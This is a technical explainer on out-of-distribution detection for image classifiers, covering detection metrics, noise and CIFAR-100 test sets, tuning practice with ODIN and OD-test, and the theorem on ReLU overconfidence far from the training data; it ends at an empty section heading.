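# Testing out-of-distribution detectors on outliers they never saw: CIFAR-100, uniform noise and low-frequency noise

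## The detection task, its scores and the three test sets

Out-of-distribution detection is the machine learning task of deciding whether a new input belongs to any of the classes a trained classifier knows. An image classifier with ten classes returns one of the ten for any input, even a photograph of something else or a square of static. A detector adds the answer "none of these", which a larger system can use to call in a person or fall back to a safe state. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the example of a medical model that keeps making confident diagnoses on difficult cases when it should pass them to a human.

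A classifier's in-distribution is the data it learned to label. An input that belongs to none of its classes is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define the detection task with two probability distributions, $P$ for the in-distribution and $Q$ for the outliers. Test images come from a mixture of $P$ and $Q$, and the detector must decide whether each one came from $P$. A common choice for $P$ is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers use another collection of images for $Q$, and a detector's score can depend heavily on which collection they pick.

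### Confidence as a detection score

A neural network classifier with $K$ classes computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ of an input $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the confidence. Its minimum is $1/K$, or 10% for CIFAR-10, which occurs only when all the logits are equal. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple detector that accepts an input if its confidence exceeds a threshold and rejects it otherwise. This detector needs no extra training, and later papers use it as a baseline.

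A classifier's confidence is a poor estimate of its chance of being right, because the exponential in the softmax turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. If nine of ten logits are 0, the confidence is 45% when the tenth is 2 and 94% when it is 5. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%. But in 90% of random pairs of a real digit and a noise image, the digit got the higher confidence. Detection can therefore work even when the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as outliers tend to score lower than in-distribution inputs.

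Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) show in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is overconfident on a photograph of a chimpanzee, though none of its ten classes is an ape.

### Why the outliers must be new

Liang and colleagues object to training a two-class classifier to separate in-distribution data from collected outliers, because there are infinitely many possible outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add that a developer may not know in advance which outliers a system will meet. For the same reason, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, require a detector to generalise to kinds of outlier that were unavailable during training.

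Training outliers help to fit or tune a detector, while test outliers serve only to evaluate it. A test distribution is unseen if no outliers of that kind were used for fitting or tuning. Holding back some images from a collection does not make them an unseen distribution, because a detector trained on half of a collection of house numbers has still been trained on house numbers. Some early methods tuned their settings on a sample from each test set, which means those distributions no longer counted as unseen. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this so that the test outliers would stay unknown.

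### AUROC and FPR95

Plain accuracy is a bad measure of a detector. If outliers are rare, a detector that accepts everything is nearly always right. Accuracy also depends on where someone sets the threshold. The standard alternative is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted, as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area under it equals a probability that is easier to think about:

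$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x) > s(z)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the detection score, $x$ a random in-distribution input and $z$ a random outlier.

Suppose three in-distribution images have confidences 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three outliers have 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40. The AUROC is the fraction of the nine possible pairs in which the in-distribution image has higher confidence than the outlier. The images at 0.95 and 0.90 have higher confidence than all three outliers, which gives six pairs. The image at 0.60 has higher confidence than the outliers at 0.50 and 0.40, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 88.9%. A perfect detector reaches 100% and random scores give 50%. A value below 50% means that outliers tend to get higher confidence than in-distribution images.

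The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the two lower outliers rose from 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.59 and 0.58, the classifier would be more overconfident, but the AUROC would still be 8/9. Meinke and colleagues use the strict inequality above, which counts a tie as a failure, so a network that gave every input the same confidence would score 0%. The more common rule counts a tie as half a success and would give that network 50%. Ties can occur in practice because two confidences can be too close for the computer's numerical precision to separate. Bitterwolf and colleagues measure such cases conservatively.

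A detector in use needs a single threshold, and FPR95 measures its performance at the threshold that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. FPR95 is the share of outliers that also pass, so lower is better. With the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, the threshold is just above the scores of the 500 photographs with the lowest confidence.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still fail almost completely on FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested plain confidence on a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, using uniform noise as the outliers. One network had an AUROC of 84.1% and an FPR95 of 98.2%. Both figures are possible if nearly all the noise images received about the same confidence and some 84% of the photographs received more. Almost every noise image would then have higher confidence than the least confident 5% of photographs, so the detector would accept it.

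FPR95 also has two meanings. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. If in-distribution inputs are the positive class instead, FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Swapping the classes leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95 greatly. In the example, where the noise scores are bunched at one level, FPR95 would be about 16% under the first definition and about 98% under the second.

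Both measures use unmodified outliers. Adversarial and guaranteed AUROC, which matter for certified detectors, bound the result after small, deliberate changes to each outlier.

### Training with outliers

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled data alone, and its training puts no direct constraint on inputs from elsewhere. Several methods add a second term to supply one. Bitterwolf and colleagues write the common form as follows, for labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and training outliers $z_j$:

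$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L_{\text{out}}(z_j)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability. The second penalises confident predictions on outliers, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. In outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, the penalty is the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform one:

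$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z)$$

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use the logarithm of the confidence instead. Both penalties are lowest when every class gets probability $1/K$, and Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the choice between them typically matters little in practice. For ten classes, the outlier exposure penalty is 2.30 for a uniform prediction and 4.15 for one that gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, so training can reduce the penalty by flattening the prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.5 for images, while Hein and colleagues set it to 1 and fill half of each training batch with noise.

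It helps to ask what perfect training on this objective would produce. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of in-distribution images at a point $x$, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of training outliers. The prediction that minimises the expected loss at $x$ is a weighted average of the true label probabilities and the uniform distribution:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(k \mid x) + \kappa\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \kappa\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

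Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, start from a mixture of this kind and derive the training objective above as a simplified case. The prediction follows the labels where in-distribution images dominate and goes to the intended $1/K$ where training outliers dominate.

Where both densities are practically zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the objective doesn't determine the prediction. An unseen test distribution may well fall in such a region, as noise does for a network trained only on photographs. The network's confidence then depends on how it happens to extrapolate, and has to be measured.

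### CIFAR-100: photographs of other things

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that later also supplied training outliers. Each dataset has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, of which 10,000 are for testing. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with 100 test images per class, and groups the classes into 20 superclasses such as "fish" and "household furniture". To test a CIFAR-10 detector, researchers use the CIFAR-100 test images, or a sample of them, as outliers.

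No class appears in both datasets, but some classes are very similar. Krizhevsky kept pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck" in CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 has a class for them. CIFAR-100 also has wolves and foxes, which look much like dogs, and leopards and tigers, which look somewhat like cats. Cattle look similar to horses and deer at this resolution. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) identifies confusable pairs by experiment with the roles reversed, using CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. It takes the outliers that look most like in-distribution data to the network and finds the CIFAR-100 test images with the most similar internal features. Automobiles were paired with buses, because both classes contain vans, and trucks were paired with pickup trucks. A van labeled "bus" is an outlier to a CIFAR-10 classifier only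 because of its label, so a perfect AUROC between these two datasets would be suspicious.

The rest of CIFAR-100 is easier to tell apart from CIFAR-10. All ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals or vehicles, as are eleven of CIFAR-100's twenty superclasses. The other nine include flowers, trees, people, and objects such as bottles and lamps. Even in these, the background can mislead a detector, since a photograph of a cloud has the same sky as a photograph of an airplane.

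Every CIFAR-100 class contributes the same number of test images, so the overall AUROC is the mean of a hundred separate AUROCs, one per class. A detector that is perfect on ninety classes and guesses on the other ten gets 95%. A detector can therefore score high while failing completely on the few classes that most resemble the in-distribution data.

These images are like the classifier's training images except for the objects they depict. They have edges, shadows and surfaces, with much the same smoothness and contrast. Such low-level properties are therefore of little help to a detector, which must rely mainly on content.

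### Uniform noise: independent pixels

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. In a uniform noise image, each number is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues made 10,000 such images for their tests. The values have mean 0.5 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{12}$, about 0.289, so contrast is high. Adjacent values are unrelated and differ by a third of the full range on average, so the image has no surfaces or outlines.

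Meinke and Hein regard these images as obviously outside the distribution for any recognition task, and a simple calculation supports this view. The probability that a uniform noise image is within 0.1 of a given photograph in all 3072 values is at most $0.2^{3072}$, or about $10^{-2147}$.

Detecting such an image requires no understanding of objects. *CSI* (2020) makes a related point with a score that measures only smoothness. It computes an image's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and compares it with the in-distribution average. Simple statistics like this can detect the resized versions of the LSUN and ImageNet photograph collections, two popular test sets in which faulty image processing left artificial noise. Uniform noise is an even clearer case, but a classifier's confidence has no built-in connection to smoothness and may miss noise that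 the statistic detects.

Uniform noise images also resemble one another. The mean of all 3,072 values varies from image to image with a standard deviation of only 0.005, so every image averages to nearly the same mid-grey. Many image classifiers end by averaging their features across the picture, which would tend to give every noise image nearly the same score. That fits the two very different figures from Liang and colleagues. If this explanation is right, testing on ten thousand uniform noise images is little more than repeating one test ten thousand times, and a detector is likely to catch either nearly all of them or nearly none.

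### Low-frequency noise: random but smooth

Low-frequency noise, or smooth noise, removes the most obvious giveaway. Meinke and colleagues describe the recipe in three steps:

1. Draw a uniform noise image.
2. Blur it with a Gaussian filter whose width $\sigma$ is a random number between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels.
3. Shift and stretch the values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, using $x' = (x - \min x)/(\max x - \min x)$.

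The last step is necessary because of what the blur does to contrast. A Gaussian filter replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, with weights that fall off as $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ at distance $r$. For independent values, the variance of a weighted average is the original variance times the sum of the squared weights. In two dimensions that sum is close to $1/(4\pi\sigma^2)$. The standard deviation therefore shrinks by the square root of this:

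$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma} \approx \frac{0.282}{\sigma}$$

Blurring with a width of 1 pixel has the same effect as averaging about 13 independent values, and it reduces the standard deviation from 0.289 to roughly 0.08. A width of 2.5 pixels is like averaging about 79 values and reduces the standard deviation to roughly 0.03. In an image of this size, the darkest and brightest values are about six standard deviations apart, so before rescaling the values span about half of the available range at the narrow width and only a fifth at the wide one. A detector could pick out such a grey image by its low contrast. Rescaling prevents this by stretching the differences by a factor of about two to five.

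The blur also makes adjacent values in the finished image correlated, whereas those in uniform noise are uncorrelated. The correlation is $e^{-1/4\sigma^2}$, which is 0.78 at a blur width $\sigma$ of 1 and 0.96 at a width of 2.5. The image shows soft patches of colour, like a badly out-of-focus photograph. It still depicts nothing, but its smoothness and contrast are roughly those of a natural image.

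| | CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | Low-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | real objects from other classes | none | none |
| Relation between adjacent values | strong, as in other photographs | none | correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Standard deviation of the values | varies with the photograph | 0.289 | about 0.16 after rescaling |
| Sharp edges and outlines | yes | no, only pixel-level static | no, only gradual changes |

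"Smooth noise" refers to slightly different images in different papers, so AUROCs on it are not strictly comparable across papers. In the original version, Hein and colleagues started half of the images from uniform noise and half from training photographs with shuffled pixels. Meinke and Hein started all of them from test photographs with shuffled pixels. Shuffling destroys the scene but keeps the photograph's colours, so a picture of mostly blue sky becomes bluish noise. For the much larger images of ImageNet classifiers, *In or Out?* (2023) uses filter widths from 10 to 85 pixels.

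### Near and far outliers

Researchers often sort test sets by their resemblance to the in-distribution data. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adopts a definition in which near outliers have similar labels and a similar style, and far outliers differ in both. Its example of a near pair is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It argues that even this pair is too easy for some safety purposes and proposes "adjacent" outliers with far more overlap, such as the same face with a different expression.

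The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) assigns CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, to the near group for CIFAR-10. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps that grouping. Its far group consists of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of scenes, and includes no synthetic noise.

The division between near and far outliers is firmer under some measures than others. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures the distances between datasets instead of relying on intuition. CIFAR-100 is near CIFAR-10, as expected. The house numbers are furthest away on the Fréchet distance, which compares two datasets as wholes, but only moderately far on measures that account for individual classes, so they fall in a middle group. For ImageNet, the usual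 split is based on how hard each set is to detect. This is convenient, but it makes it circular to explain a detector's poor performance by saying that the outliers were near.

Noise is hard to place in this scheme. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) counts Gaussian noise as far, and uniform and low-frequency noise are also far in content, though low-frequency noise is much closer to photographs in smoothness than uniform noise is. Far outliers are also not always easier to detect. Using plain confidence as the score, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a CIFAR-10 classifier separated its own images from Gaussian noise slightly better than from photographs of scenes, with AUROCs of 97% and 95%. A CIFAR-100 classifier did worse on the noise (88%) than on the scenes (91%).

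## ODIN and OD-test: tuning detectors on the outliers they will meet

A detector that uses plain confidence has only a threshold to tune. In 2017 Liang and colleagues proposed ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks"), which computes confidence differently without changing the trained classifier. The new computation has two settings, and they chose the values using samples of the same outliers on which they then tested the detector.

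### How ODIN works

ODIN first divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The largest of the resulting probabilities is the score, written $S(x;T)$ below. Ordinary confidence is the case $T=1$. A high temperature pushes every score down towards $1/K$, which would not matter for detection if the order of the scores stayed the same. But the order can change. For large $T$ the score is approximately

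$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[f_{\max}(x) - f_i(x)\big]\right)$$

so it ranks images by the average lead of the top logit over the others. Ordinary confidence depends mostly on the closest rivals. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes, while an outlier has 5 for one class and 1 for the other nine. At $T=1$ the outlier has the higher confidence, 86% against 73%. At $T=1000$ the dog is ahead, 10.08% against 10.04%. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real dog photograph from CIFAR-10, where "cat" was a close second and the vehicle classes were far behind. In their experiments the benefit levelled off at temperatures above about 100.

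The second step changes the image. ODIN computes the gradient of the log score with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

This reverses the usual adversarial attack, which lowers the score of the correct class. To a first approximation, the log score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for in-distribution images than for most outliers, so the change widens the gap between their scores. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

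ODIN then runs the altered image through the network and accepts the input if $S(\tilde{x};T)$ exceeds a threshold. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one forward pass for plain confidence.

### The published gains

The main experiments used seven sets of outliers. Five contained photographs. Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN each supplied two sets, one cropped and one resized, and iSUN, another scene dataset, supplied one set of resized images. The other two sets were uniform noise and Gaussian noise. For the Gaussian noise, Liang and colleagues drew each value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clipped it to the range from 0 to 1. About 62% of the values become exactly 0 or 1, which gives these images even higher contrast than uniform noise.

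For each outlier set, they held out 1,000 images and used them to try all 210 combinations of ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the remaining images. The table gives some of the results for one type of network, a DenseNet.

| Classifier trained on | Outliers | FPR95, plain confidence | FPR95, ODIN |
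|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | uniform noise | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | uniform noise | 88.3% | 0.5% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | uniform noise | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

These were large gains in 2017, and later papers adopted ODIN as a standard comparison. ODIN nearly eliminated errors on uniform noise, but it only slightly improved detection of photographs from the same source as the training images. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC rose only from 89.0% to 89.8%.

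Uniform noise also benefits most from this way of tuning, since its images are nearly all alike. Some setting can reject this particular noise, but the results don't show that anyone would have found that setting without the noise. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the search chose a temperature of 1000 for all five photograph sets and a temperature of 1 for both kinds of noise. The good results on photographs and on noise therefore come from two differently tuned detectors, and a deployed system would have to use just one of them.

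### What tuning on the test outliers measures

Let $A(\theta, Q)$ be the AUROC of a detector with settings $\theta$ on outliers from $Q$. Tuning separately for each of $m$ test sets aims at the left-hand side of this inequality, and a detector with one fixed setting can at best reach the right-hand side:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{\theta} A(\theta, Q_j) \;\ge\; \max_{\theta}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} A(\theta, Q_j)$$

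The difference measures the gain from knowing which outliers the detector will meet. Even the right-hand side is optimistic, because finding the best single setting still requires all the test sets.

Liang and colleagues anticipated the objection by tuning ODIN on each of the seven sets in turn and testing it on the others. They concluded that the choice of tuning outliers appeared unimportant. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this was nearly true. Tuning on either kind of noise gave an FPR95 of 4.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet, the same as tuning on Tiny ImageNet itself. The exception was cropped LSUN. Tuning on it raised FPR95 from 7.5% to 14.9% on resized Tiny ImageNet, and from 0.0% to 4.5% on one of the two kinds of noise. However, the comparison covered only classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, so it left out the case in which noise and photographs had needed opposite temperatures. It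 also didn't include CIFAR-100 as an outlier set.

Other results suggest that the choice often does matter. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each class, also had its settings fitted separately to each outlier set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) reports that both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector perform worse when tuned on adversarial examples instead of real outliers. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), neither detector was consistently better even though both could use outlier samples. The Mahalanobis detector won on 11 of 16 dataset pairs with one amount of available data, and ODIN won on 10 of 16 with another.

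### OD-test: a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a protocol called OD-test that keeps the tuning outliers apart from the test outliers. It has three steps:

1. Train whatever the detector needs, such as a classifier, on in-distribution data alone.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate held-out in-distribution images from one set of outliers.
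3. Measure accuracy on fresh in-distribution images mixed with a different set of outliers.

The procedure then repeats with every compatible combination of datasets and averages the results. If the third step used the same outliers as the second, the procedure would be the same as the earlier practice.

Shafaei and colleagues report accuracy on equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers, so guessing gets 50%. This is a stricter test than AUROC because the threshold chosen on the tuning outliers also has to work on new ones. Suppose every in-distribution image scores above 0.9 and every tuning outlier below 0.3. Any threshold between those values is perfect on the tuning data, and a method might choose 0.5. If all the test outliers score 0.7, the AUROC on them is still 100%, but the detector accepts every one and its accuracy is 50%. A low accuracy in OD-test can therefore come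 from a score that separates outliers poorly or from a badly placed threshold.

Shafaei and colleagues used six datasets in turn as the in-distribution: handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The outliers came from the other datasets in this group, a set of printed letters, uniform noise, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Where two datasets shared classes, as CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet do, they removed the overlap. This left 46 pairs of an in-distribution and a tuning set. For each pair, six or seven other outlier sets remained for testing, which gave 308 experiments per detector.

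The detectors came from several traditions. Besides plain confidence and ODIN, there were:

- a linear classifier on the logits, and OpenMax, which adds a probability for an unknown class
- MC-Dropout and deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks or of several randomly thinned copies of one network
- the distance to the nearest training images
- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it
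- the image's likelihood under PixelCNN++, a model of the distribution of images
- an ordinary two-class network trained to separate the in-distribution data from the tuning outliers

The two-class network shows most clearly why testing on a third dataset is useful. It was almost perfect on new images from the two datasets it had learned to separate, but averaged 68% on outliers from a third. The older protocol would have ranked it at or near the top.

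ODIN still led on the larger and more varied images, but its accuracy was well below what its original results had suggested. An FPR95 of 4.3% corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% on a balanced mixture of inliers and outliers, whereas all the methods in OD-test averaged between 60% and 78% on the harder datasets. These figures come from different networks and outliers, so the whole drop can't be attributed to tuning.

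Lower in the ranking, the order did not match the methods' reputations. The distance to a single nearest training image beat both plain confidence and the deep ensemble on average, although it did little better than chance on the larger images. The linear classifier on the logits beat MC-Dropout and the ensemble, which need more computation. PixelCNN++ did worse than guessing in some settings. In the shorter conference version, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2019), Shafaei and colleagues also note that detection worked better with the weaker of their two image classifiers.

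The averages are less useful to anyone interested in a particular kind of outlier, because they pool cases as different as tuning on CIFAR-100 and testing on uniform noise, tuning on noise and testing on CIFAR-100, and tuning on one kind of noise and testing on the other. The last case barely tests detectors on unseen outliers. Shafaei and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting can produce good results when the tuning and test outliers are similar, and they average over many combinations to address this.

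### When tuning on known outliers is reasonable

People who deploy a classifier often know some of the outliers to expect. The operator of a chest X-ray classifier, for example, can expect X-rays of other body parts and badly exposed images, and should use examples of them. When a detector is tuned on a held-out sample of those outliers, its result is the right estimate of its performance on them, but not on outliers that nobody anticipated.

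Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of tuning set can change the ranking of current detectors. They also tuned detectors on Gaussian noise and tested them on photographs. VRA, which reshapes the network's internal activations using three adjustable values, had an AUROC of 71.8% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 when tuned on noise and 86.2% when tuned with their own procedure. A nearest-neighbour detector with a single setting scored 89.6% with both tuning methods, since a detector that adapts less to its tuning outliers can lose less accuracy when they are unrepresentative.

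Their procedure needs no outside outliers. It removes some classes from the training data, trains a new network on the rest, and tunes the detector using the removed classes as outliers. For CIFAR-10 they removed between one and five classes and repeated each choice ten times, so the method requires training many extra networks. Its results were mostly close to those from tuning on real outliers, but one detector with seven adjustable values scored 86.8% instead of 89.7% on near outliers.

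### What benchmarks now require

In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues list ODIN among the methods whose settings earlier work had chosen using test samples. Their benchmark provides separate validation outliers for tuning, whose categories must not overlap with those of the test outliers. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that the test set omits. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. The software tries each setting and keeps the one with the best AUROC on the validation data. When tuned this way, ODIN does worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10.

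Training outliers must also share no categories with the test outliers. The first version of OpenOOD allowed overlap, which Zhang and colleagues say turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

In-distribution images used for tuning should also be kept out of the test. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) criticises a method that used no outliers but was tuned on in-distribution images that reappeared in the test, which may have inflated its results. OpenOOD v1.5 avoids this by tuning on 1,000 CIFAR test images that it excludes from the final test.

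Recent work largely follows this pattern. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, publishes the range of settings searched for each detector and selects among them automatically. It searches eight combinations for ODIN, compared with the original 210. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses validation outliers only for tuning and model selection, and these share no labels with the test outliers.

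Requiring test outliers to belong to different categories from the validation outliers is a weaker condition than requiring them to come from an unseen distribution. For CIFAR-10, the validation outliers and one of the two near test sets both come from Tiny ImageNet, so they share a source and image processing even though they show different objects. CIFAR-100, the other near test set, meets the stricter condition. Uniform and low-frequency noise would too, but OpenOOD v1.5 includes neither. At ImageNet scale, *In or Out?* uses synthetic images of this kind as separate tests.

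## A classifier trained against low-frequency noise

ODIN needed different settings for photographs and for noise. Hein and colleagues instead trained a classifier to have low confidence on low-frequency noise, then tested it on every set of outliers without retuning. The classifier did not see CIFAR-100 or house numbers during training. Hein and colleagues changed the training because they had proved a theorem implying that rescaling a trained network's outputs cannot prevent high confidence far from the training data.

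### Confidence far from the training data

The theorem concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so for any given image each unit is either on or off. While this on/off pattern stays the same, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. Each pattern holds within a flat-sided region of the input space, and a network has finitely many such regions. The same is true of networks with convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling.

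Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. For almost any $x$, there is a class $k$ whose probability approaches 100%:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

"Almost any" excludes only a set of inputs with zero volume. The theorem also assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate unless its output were constant.

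The proof follows the scaled input along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually reach a region where it stays forever. In that region $V$ and $a$ are fixed, and the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. Let $k$ be the class for which $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ is largest. Because the rows differ, almost every $x$ has only one such class, and its probability is

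$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} \exp\big(a_l - a_k - \alpha\langle v_k - v_l,\, x\rangle\big)}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, which leaves a probability of 1.

Suppose a network has two classes, with logits of $0.3\alpha$ and $0.2\alpha + 1$ in the last region. The first class leads by $0.1\alpha - 1$, so its probability is 50% at $\alpha = 10$, 98% at 50 and 99.99% at 100. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1000, as ODIN does, makes the lead a thousand times smaller but doesn't stop it from growing with $\alpha$. ODIN's change to the pixels doesn't help either, since it moves the input towards higher confidence.

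Other kinds of classifier can have low confidence far from the data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the confidence approaches $1/K$, as Hein and colleagues proved. They called obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. Meinke and Hein later obtained one by combining the classifier with estimates of the in-distribution and outlier densities.

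Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, found a simpler fix, which is to add an extra class for outliers. The logit for this class depends on the squares of the network's internal features. The ordinary logits are linear in those features, so the extra logit overtakes them as the features grow. Training with outliers is not enough by itself. In a two-class toy problem, the confidence of a network trained with outlier exposure first fell with distance from the data, then rose again further out.

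Another approach is to average predictions over many plausible values of the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) argues that the problem comes mainly from ignoring uncertainty about the weights. Averaging lowers the limiting confidence below 100%, but not necessarily to $1/K$, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out.

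The theorem matters most for inputs that have no upper limit, such as time. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extend it to cases where only some of the inputs grow. They trained one of their networks on data from 2005 to 2008 to classify the severity of the disease from a brain scan and its date. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.10 on test data from the same period and 0.52 on data from 2016 to 2022. Averaging over the weights of the last layer reduced the error on the later data to 0.38. Accuracy also fell sharply on the later data, so the growth of the time input may not explain all of the increase in calibration error.

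The theorem does not automatically extend to other architectures. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, and Rashid and colleagues note that the logits of a network with such a layer stay bounded. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove a bound on the average output of infinitely wide trained networks with at least one layer norm. Bounded logits keep confidence below 100%, but it can still be very high. Smooth activation functions also need separate study. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measured case in which the output of a network using GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, kept growing on both sides, even though one tail of the GELU flattens to zero.

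Less extreme shifts can have the opposite effect. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that as inputs move away from the training distribution, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. This is compatible with the theorem, which applies as an input is scaled without limit and does not specify how soon confidence starts to rise.

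### Why the theorem does not cover images

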